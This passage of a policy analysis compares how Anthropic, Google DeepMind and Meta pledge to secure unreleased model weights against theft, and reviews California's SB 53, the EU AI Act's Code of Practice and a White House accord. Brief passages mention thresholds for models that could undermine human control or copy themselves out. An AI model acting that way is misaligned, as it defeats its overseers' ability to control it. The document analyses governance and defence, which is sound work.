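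Most of these criteria specify a type of measure but set no standard for how good it has to be. Anthropic chose this approach in October 2024, when it made its ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive so that it could adapt them. The only number is the staffing figure, which measures effort rather than protection. Anthropic only just reached the range, and "security-adjacent" work could include many kinds of jobs.

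The audits improve on Meta's pledges, which require no outside check of weight security. Anthropic said that earlier audits had led to important suggestions for improving its design. But the policy only requires it to share the findings with management and doesn't require it to publish them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company has met the standard. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the weights are secure.

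### How two of the controls work

Anthropic said its approach involved more than 100 security controls. It described two in enough detail to show how they would hinder a theft.

Two-party authorisation makes a single compromised account much less useful to a thief. Employees who need the weights have to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A gang that tricked an engineer into revealing a password would still need the key, and would then have to fool a colleague into approving the request. Two-party authorisation also makes theft harder for a dishonest engineer, though ASL-3 doesn't require protection against one. The control fails if the two employees conspire, or if the second approves requests without reading them.

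Limits on outgoing bandwidth help if an attacker gets past the approval system, for example through a flaw in the servers. Like the cap that RAND proposed, they slow down copying. Unusual traffic also alerts the security team, which can block it. The limits don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so physical security has to prevent that.

Anthropic called its first limits on outbound data preliminary. It expected eventually to lower them enough that even an attacker who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems would struggle to copy the weights unnoticed, so they were evidently not that low in May 2025. Setting up the limits had already been useful because the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic said it might one day have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

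Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some controls had gaps at launch. The report gives no results from attack tests. Still, it is far more informative than the five bullet points Meta published about Muse Spark, which mention neither of these controls.

### What Anthropic promised to do if security wasn't ready

Version 2.2 had a procedure for a model that needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic could provide it. The company would act "promptly", with no set deadline. It would start with interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker or simpler, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve the measures and share their plan with the board and the trust.

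If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. It thought it would rarely have to do this, and the isolated network gave it an easier alternative, but the rule at least covered weights that already existed. Neither of Meta's frameworks has an equivalent promise.

The company also said that if a model required ASL-3 security, it would not train any other model as capable until it had that security. Suppose Anthropic finished such a model in June while a larger one was still in training. It could keep training the larger model until its effective compute equaled the June model's, and then it would have to pause. It could continue training smaller models throughout. Anthropic could resume without having the deployment safeguards ready, which makes sense because a model without users can still be stolen.

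The policy had two weaknesses. The procedure covered only missing ASL-3 safeguards, and there was no similar procedure for ASL-4. Anthropic also said in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and make the case to the US government for regulation.

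### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced these rules on 24 February 2026. Four smaller updates followed, and the current text appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will argue for the industry recommendations, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

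Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet.

The reasoning is more convincing for pauses than for weight security. A developer that pauses may lose its lead to less careful rivals, but strong security helps protect that lead from thieves, who could be even less careful. Strong security can slow research, though, so there is some competitive pressure against it too.

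In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said that the move from version 2.2 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The old policy's footnote about competitors applied when a rival had crossed a threshold without protections or was about to. Anthropic could cite the footnote as a warning, but by its own account it was preparing for something that had not happened.

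### Which security duties remain

Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework, so "duty" here means something the company has publicly committed to do regardless of what its competitors do.

| Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 security at the lower weapons threshold | Kept: Anthropic will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections |
| List of attackers in and out of scope | None |
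| Staffing, audit and third-party criteria for weight security | None |
| Delete the weights if no interim protection is adequate | None |
| Pause training until ASL-3 security is ready | None, but Anthropic may delay in certain competitive situations |
| At least ASL-4 security for dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Security research and internal monitoring; RAND SL4 is a recommendation to the industry |
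| Yearly outside review of procedure | Kept |

Anthropic's most important remaining duty is to keep its protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It may change the details, but it says its measures will stay "equally or more robust" and that it will report updates. Dropping two-party authorisation without an equally good replacement would therefore break the commitment. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry secure the same models to roughly SL4.

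Anthropic's recommendation to industry for the lower weapons threshold is modest, and less strict than its own commitment. It mentions precautions against "opportunistic theft", which ASL-2 was meant to stop.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the protections for each covered model and how well they work. If Anthropic later departs from a practice it has described, it must track and report any noteworthy change. It can therefore weaken a control as long as it discloses this and makes a strong attempt not to raise the risk significantly. Its February 2026 report gives an overview of weight security and lists notable controls. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by Anthropic's own models, a threat that wasn't on the ASL-3 list of attackers.

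### The AI research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

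Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include AI's own contribution. Dramatic acceleration means the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, with a trend that seems likely to speed up further. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

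Two of the measures that follow concern security directly. The first is to complete "moonshot" research projects on protecting against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had launched these by April 2026. The measure requires only that Anthropic do the research, so the company could fulfil it even if every project failed and a foreign intelligence service could still steal the weights.

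The second is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. That would cover the engineers with access whom ASL-3 left out, although a log may reveal a theft only afterwards. The remaining measures are alignment assessments, better internal testing of safeguards against jailbreaks, and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached its goal for internal testing on 6 October, nearly three months early. The policy itself sets no deadline for any of these measures.

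None of them requires a particular level of protection for the weights. Version 2.2 was much firmer about similar findings, requiring at least ASL-4 security if Anthropic observed or projected two years of average progress within one year (the old AI R&D-5 threshold). As early as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic expected that such acceleration would require protection against theft by states. The November finding might not have met the old threshold exactly, because the old and new tests use different baselines.

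SL4 could still become more than a recommendation in two situations. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a model past the research threshold, it would delay development until it had a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk was contained. If every competitor that would soon have such a model could make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic would match their overall level of protection or wait until it could. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly that either situation applies.

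Anthropic can also delay a model when no rule requires it, and it recently did. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed a model's release and limited employees' use of it. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve its safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking. Neither account mentions weight theft as a reason for the delay.

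## Google DeepMind's security levels

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind recommends a RAND-based level of security for each critical capability on its list. It adopted this approach in the second version of its framework, published on 4 February 2025, a day after Meta's first. Its web page *Frontier Safety* lists four versions, the newest of which (3.1) is dated 17 April 2026, nine days after Meta's rewrite. Over the two years between the first version and the newest, Google became clearer about how much security a dangerous model needs, but its account of what it will do if that security isn't ready became vaguer.

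### Five levels of staff access

Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. It centered on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. It also defined five security levels for model weights, with concrete measures for each.

| Level | Access to the weights | Measures | Rough RAND equivalent |
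|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic access control | Multi-factor authentication, secure software development, red-team tests | None given |
| 1 | Limited, for the most valuable models | Locked storage for models and checkpoints, development models kept apart from those in use, a record of each model's origin that nobody can forge | 3 |
| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can reach them alone, except for a business need | Changes to the software that staff use to build and run models | 3 to 4 |
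| 3 | Core researchers can reach them only from special workstations | Hardened, tamper-resistant machines that keep detailed logs | 4 |
| 4 | Staff generally cannot reach them, even with a colleague's approval | Dedicated hardware, and chips that protect data while processing it | 5 |

Each higher level mainly tightens the limits on Google's own staff. At level 2, an engineer outside the core team who wanted to copy a model would normally need an accomplice. At level 4, even two engineers working together would usually fail. The limits also hinder outside hackers, who often get in by taking over an employee's account.

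An auditor could check most of these measures by looking at the workstations and the storage settings. But Google hadn't yet decided which level each capability required, and left that for a later version. So a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might have stayed at level 1 or gone to level 4.

### What happened to the hold on development

In 2024, Google said that if a model passed an early warning test before its protections were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. A pause was therefore only one of the options, but Google said that either option had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security.

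To get enough notice before a model reached a critical capability level (CCL), Google aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to design the tests to trigger a warning at least one such interval before the model reached the CCL.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0, contains a weaker pledge. If the available mitigations might not be enough, Google's response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until adequate ones can be applied, which does not commit Google to a pause.

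By September 2025, the sentence was gone from the section on response plans in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, doesn't mention a hold, and its change log gives only a date for version 3.0, without explaining the change.

Google now lists the conditions under which it considers a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". For a model that has reached a CCL for misuse, one condition covers safeguards against harmful use and another covers the security of the weights. The safeguards condition applies only when Google releases the model outside the company, so weight security is the only one of the two that Google must satisfy before it trains the model further.

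This seems to imply a pause if security falls short, though Google doesn't say so explicitly. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind introduced the conditions with "for example", which left open other ways of accepting the risk. Google deleted those words in version 3.1, so the newest text is slightly firmer, though still much less direct than the 2024 promise.

Google DeepMind has also dropped its testing schedule. It now promises a full assessment before a new model's first release outside the company, and another if a later version is materially more capable. It says it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, but it sets no testing interval in time or computing power. A model could therefore reach a CCL months before the assessment that would trigger stronger security, much as in Meta's frameworks. In a post on version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it also applies security measures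 before models reach its thresholds, which would narrow this gap in security, but it didn't say how strong those early measures are.

### RAND's goals without RAND's measures

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced its own five security levels with RAND's and assigned one to each CCL for misuse. It recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for a model that could substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

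This made Google DeepMind's security levels clearer, because an outsider could now look up a capability, find its level and read in RAND's report what kind of attacker that level should stop. Meta's framework, published the day before, had nothing comparable.

Google DeepMind adopted the goals behind RAND's levels but not the benchmark measures. Its recommendation for a weapons-capable model is security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". If an engineer kept a copy of the weights on a laptop, Google would fail RAND's SL2 benchmark, which requires weights to stay on servers. But Google could argue that the laptop was well encrypted and that an attacker with $10,000 would probably still fail to get the weights, which is all the goal requires. Nobody outside the company could disprove this. The 2024 scale instead included a specific requirement for locked storage, which Google either met or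 didn't.

Google had decent reasons for this choice, including the speed at which security measures change and RAND's own caveats about the benchmarks. A generic list may also be a poor fit for a company that designs its own chips and data centres. But Google could have solved that problem by publishing a list for its own systems, as it had done less than nine months earlier.

The switch also dropped protection against insiders from the recommendation for most of the dangerous capabilities. All of Google's old levels above 0 restricted what employees could do, whereas RAND's levels don't protect against insiders until SL3. Google's rough conversion to the levels in an earlier RAND working paper would put SL2 between Google's old levels 0 and 1. Google DeepMind justified SL2 for the weapons capability by arguing that the people such a model would help have few resources and are unlikely to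 seriously threaten its weights. It didn't discuss employees, who need few resources because they already have access.

### Security Level 2+

Google partly fixed this in April 2026. Google DeepMind now recommends "Security Level 2+" for its weapons, cyber and manipulation capabilities. The new level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures designed to address insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google gives these examples:

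- teams that specialise in insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- attack exercises that imitate well-resourced adversaries, including the persistent groups that often work for states
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

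Google says only that the additional measures "may include" these, so it could leave any of them out. Some may not be new, since Google lists background checks elsewhere in the document among the baseline controls it already has.

It's also hard to tell how far Level 2+ falls short of RAND's SL3. Google's additional measures address roughly the same attackers that SL3 is meant to defeat, but addressing a risk is a weaker aim than defeating an attacker. Google DeepMind treats Level 3 as a further step, with measures to prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone. At Level 2+, an employee might therefore still be able to copy a model without a second person's approval, which Anthropic already required for its ASL-3 models.

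Google DeepMind gives reasons for each recommendation. Most of them include an argument for stopping at the chosen level.

| Capability | Level | Why this much | Why no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be thieves of RAND's OC3 class |
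| Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage, and more security would cost innovation |
| Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | 2+ | Harm could be severe | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
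| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models, with lasting effects | The acceleration comes from whole systems and workflows as well as the model |
| Can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly get far more dangerous models | None: Google accepts substantial costs to innovation |

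The weapons argument, like Anthropic's reason for leaving out states, doesn't account for thieves who pass the model on. A criminal gang could steal the weights for ransom and publish them if Google refused to pay. The amateurs who benefit most from the model would then have it without needing to steal it. Google mentions the danger of a leak in its reasons for Level 2+, but it sets the level by the skills of the people who would use the model.

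The cyber argument depends on defenders knowing about the theft. Google expects society to adapt "as a response to exfiltration", but an intelligence service that copied a model would have strong reason to keep it secret. Defenders could still prepare for similar models, since Google and its rivals would presumably be selling them to security teams. Organisations that update their software slowly, such as many hospitals, would be exposed for longer.

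Google's treatment of AI research doesn't fit well with its reasoning about weapons. For weapons, it considers who would benefit from a stolen model and whether they could steal it. A model that speeds up AI research is most useful to those with enormous computing power, mostly states and large companies. RAND's SL3 isn't meant to stop states, so by the same reasoning Google should recommend at least SL4. Google responds that the weights are worth less without its internal tools and workflows. That is plausible, although a state with a strong AI industry could build its own.

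Models also reach the Level 3 threshold late. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind applied it to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development. By version 3.1, it had removed "can", so the model must already have accelerated development. It had also dropped the example of doubling the earlier rate of progress. By the time Google DeepMind could confirm the acceleration, the model might have been running inside the company for months.

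This makes preparation more important. Google DeepMind (2025) said in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, its post on version 2.0, that building the necessary security "will take time". But in version 3.1, it says it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always predict what will be appropriate. Waiting is reasonable for details such as software settings, but it is a poor plan for a data centre.

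### Ways round the recommended level

Google can continue developing a model without reaching the recommended security level. Google DeepMind also accepts the risk if it judges the existing security adequate for another reason, such as matching or exceeding the protection of other models with similar capabilities, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

If a Gemini model reached the weapons CCL while Google's protection was still at plain SL2, the framework would allow Google to delay further training until the extra measures were in place. It would also allow Google to continue the same day, after noting that two rivals protect equally capable models at about SL2 and calling its own security adequate.

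Google doesn't say which rivals count, so on a literal reading one careless company might be enough. It also doesn't explain how it would know what rivals do, given how little a company like Meta discloses. If other developers had the same rule, each could cite the others, and all could stay below the level Google considers the minimum for the field.

Under a related provision, Google DeepMind may lower its recommendation if other publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security. "Publicly available" could mean that anyone can download the models or that people can use them only through a company's servers. As with Meta's comparisons with rivals in 2025, lowering the recommendation makes sense only in the first case.

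The exception for open release does not by itself allow Google to publish a model's weights. Publishing them is a form of external deployment, so Google would also have to find that its safeguards against misuse had reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This should be difficult when anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by further training. However, Google DeepMind may take into account what other public models can do, and it decides for itself both whether the exception applies and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

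Google DeepMind recommends no security level for the lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, that Google added in April 2026. It requires only that it judge security adequate for models that reach them. One of these thresholds covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out their significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind says its security measures also protect against a model copying itself out, but acknowledges that RAND's scale wasn't designed for risks of this kind.

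### If other developers don't follow

Google DeepMind presents its levels as recommendations to the whole field, and says they will be "of limited social utility" unless everyone applies them. In version 2.0 of its framework, it also warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar. It has since removed that warning, but much of the substance remains in the rule about matching other companies' security.

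A rough calculation supports Google's view that one company can't achieve much alone. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is about 41%. If Google alone reduces its risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 35%, but if all five companies do so, it falls to about 5%. The benefit of acting alone might be smaller still, because thieves who can't get into Google may try another company.

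If Google is ahead and no other company has the capability, however, reducing the risk of theft from 10% to 1% removes nine-tenths of the danger. Google DeepMind most emphasizes collective action for Level 4, which it says "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". But a company that could automate its own AI research might well be the first to do so, and until others caught up, the risk of theft would depend only on that company's security.

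In its 2025 post, Google DeepMind called this a collective-action problem, much as Anthropic later did, and asked developers to work towards common standards. That is a reason for a company to want rules that also bind its competitors, but not necessarily a reason for a leading company to wait for them.

### Who makes the judgements

Nearly all of these exceptions depend on what Google "assesses", so it matters who does the assessing. In version 3.1's new one-paragraph section on governance, Google DeepMind says it has clearly allocated responsibilities across the organisation, with legal, compliance and safety reviews, but it names no post or committee. Meta, by contrast, now names the two officers who assign a model's risk tier.

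*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review published on Substack, welcomed Level 2+ and the new tracked levels and described the update as an overall improvement. But it called the governance section thin and criticised Google's continued reliance on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. That criticism seems right, and the reliance on internal judgement is probably the more serious problem for weight security, because a better-defined level is of little use if the company can quietly decide that a lower one is enough.

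Google DeepMind says its security infrastructure undergoes penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and that it uses the results to improve security. It doesn't promise to publish the results or to have an outside auditor confirm that a model has reached its security level. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments. The framework has no equivalent promise to inform the public.

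### What Google has found in its Gemini models

Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its CCLs to warn that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro has crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents.

An alert requires Google to assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. It doesn't trigger Level 2+, which Google recommends only for models that reach a CCL. The response plan will usually consist mainly of further mitigations. But if Google DeepMind concludes that the model is still far from the CCL and that its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too sensitive, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether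 Google changed it for that reason or to avoid an inconvenient warning.

Google was more cautious with its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026, it said it would withhold the model, its most powerful, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. This alone doesn't show that Argon had reached a CCL. The restriction makes misuse by ordinary users less likely, but does little to stop someone stealing the weights. It may even make the weights more attractive to thieves, since fewer people can use the model legitimately.

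Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It assesses the model against Google's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by independent evaluators. Google found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, with people still involved, but it found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Google therefore presumably doesn't consider the acceleration threshold reached, and Level 3 wouldn't yet apply on those grounds. Expected progress of the kind Anthropic cited in November wouldn't be enough under Google's definition.

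This is far more than Google disclosed about some earlier models. In 2025, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had criticised the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as meagre and worrying. But the new report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has no section devoted to the theft of weights. Its sections cover training, safeguards during use, monitoring of accounts, control of the model itself and access for trusted users. Google DeepMind also does not state in its framework which security level its systems meet today, only that its overall security "may commonly exceed" the levels it recommends.

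## Laws and government agreements on securing unreleased weights

Until recently, a company that broke one of these pledges risked little more than bad publicity. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine large AI developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. The European Union has imposed a security duty that applies regardless of what a company has promised. Meta, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. None of these measures requires a particular level of protection, such as RAND's SL3.

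### What SB 53 asks of a framework

SB 53's main rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Meta, Anthropic and Google presumably all qualify.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The framework must therefore address both tampering and theft, whether by employees or outsiders. It must also cover unreleased frontier models whatever their risk rating, so the requirement applies even before a model's risk has been tested.

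But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company that accurately described weak security and then followed that description would comply.

Meta's 2026 framework mentions tampering and "internal and external threat actors", neither of which appeared in the 2025 text. SB 53 probably prompted these additions, because their wording is very close to the statute's. However, the law covers unreleased weights, while Meta's baseline covers "models we release". The two upper risk tiers have their own controls, but a moderate-risk model that Meta decided never to release might not be covered by either the baseline or those controls.

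Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it still calls voluntary. It could argue that only the compliance framework is enforceable, but the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which seems to fit both documents.

### Proving a breach

A company that doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue to recover it, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Meta's 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, or roughly $1 million every three minutes. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might treat a month of unguarded weights as one violation or as thirty.

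It is harder to prove that a company has broken a commitment when the commitment is less specific. The table is based on the assumption that each commitment belongs to the framework that legally binds the company.

| Commitment | What the Attorney General would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Meta, high-risk model: "heightened access controls to model weights" | Access was no tighter than for Meta's other models |
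| Meta, critical-risk model: protection as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | A missing control would have worked, and Meta could reasonably have paid for it |
| Google DeepMind, weapons-capable model: Level 2+, or other security that it judges adequate | Google never made that judgement, or had no basis for it |
| Anthropic: protections at least as robust as those of May 2025 | A control such as two-party authorisation had gone, and nothing equally good had replaced it |
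| The specific pledge invented earlier: an outside audit twice a year, with a published verdict | A verdict was missing |

The last of these can be checked on a website. The second would require a long argument between experts about cost, and Meta would hold most of the evidence. Although SB 53 is a transparency law, it therefore gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

An early dispute about another part of a framework shows how this can work. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Whoever was right, the Midas Project could make this argument only because OpenAI's framework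 set a fairly definite condition. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards would have given it little basis for a complaint.

Two other parts of the law limit the advantage of a vague framework. The first bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company carries out its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Meta has said it keeps a central inventory of its weights. If no inventory existed, that statement could violate the ban even though Meta's framework never promised an inventory.

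The second is the rule on redactions, which lets a company black out passages to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. Meta could therefore write down how many people have access and which attackers it plans for, publish a redacted version, and leave the Attorney General to demand the redacted parts if something went wrong. This answers much of the objection that detailed pledges help thieves.

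SB 53 also lets a company change a promise that has become inconvenient, but the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It's unclear whether the general reasons in Meta's April 2026 announcement are enough to justify a change such as replacing "a small number of experts" with "heightened access controls".

### What California would hear about

California's SB 53 doesn't necessarily require a developer to report a theft of model weights. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but theft of the weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a criminal gang copied a dangerous model but hadn't yet used it, this part of the definition wouldn't apply. The office could do more with a warning before anyone was hurt.

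The Attorney General may be more likely to learn of poor security from an employee. The act protects staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include people who guard weights. They can go to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe their employer has violated the act, including its requirement to follow the company's own framework. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

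Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including models they haven't released. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so they are much more useful to officials than to outsiders.

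An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, preferred the approach of New York's RAISE Act, which as passed by the legislature required reasonable cybersecurity protections. Under such a rule, following a vague framework would not protect a developer, because a court could judge the security itself. New York's governor then signed the RAISE Act on condition of amendments that moved it towards California's model.

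### The European security goal

The EU's AI Act regulates the security itself. Article 55 requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. "Adequate" is hardly more precise than "robust" in the Seoul commitments, but the European Commission decides whether a company complies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would be nearly $5 billion. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over these models.

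The detail is in a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply. In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask each signatory to set a Security Goal that names the attackers its protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Meta's 2026 framework refers only to internal and external threat actors, without specifying their type or capability. Anthropic's 2025 standard was much more specific, but it excluded insiders with access to the weights. That exclusion would be hard to reconcile with the Code unless "insider threats" has a very narrow meaning.

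The Code also lists measures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes several of those for unreleased models:

- a secure registry of every device and location that holds the weights
- controls against copying weights to devices the company doesn't manage
- protection for weights in storage and in transit
- data centres open only to staff who need to be there, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and equipment

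A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is close to a compromise between RAND's goals and its benchmarks, since the company has some freedom but must explain its choices against a concrete list. Some of the measures also appear in the companies' own documents. Several of Google's examples for Level 2+, such as background checks, resemble the Code's measures against insiders, and Meta's inventory of weights is much like the Code's registry.

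Signatories of the Code report serious breaches to the EU's AI Office, and have five days to do so if the breach involves the theft of weights. Unlike in California, this applies even if nobody was hurt. The AI Office also receives the company's full framework, while the public may get only a summary. A regulator could therefore discover that a Security Goal was weak or that a company had missed it, but an outsider probably couldn't.

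Under the Code, a signatory must protect a model until it has made the weights publicly available or securely deleted them. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can already download. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 may therefore have exempted other companies' weaker models from the Code's security measures. This exemption makes sense if the open model is more capable in every dangerous area, but less sense if the weaker model has a skill, such as virology, that the open one lacks.

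A company that publishes a model's weights still has other duties under the AI Act. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk. Meta would therefore have to assess and reduce the risks of such a model even if it planned to publish the weights.

### Meta's refusal to sign

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also shared European businesses' worry that the Code would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe. None of these objections was specifically about weight security. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that disliked the rest of the Code could therefore still have accepted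 its security measures.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55. The Act requires a company that hasn't signed to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta could do that with its own framework and fuller documents given privately to the Commission. But the Commission would probably compare them with the Code, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described as a minimum standard of practice. If Meta offered only "heightened access controls", the Commission could ask which attackers those controls were meant to stop.

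The Act has a larger gap for critical-risk models, because its duties apply to companies that place models on the European market. Meta would probably not do that with a model it considered too dangerous to release. A model kept on American servers for research might never come under Article 55, even though a thief could use it against Europeans. California's law does cover such a model, because it applies to unreleased weights and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model.

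### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

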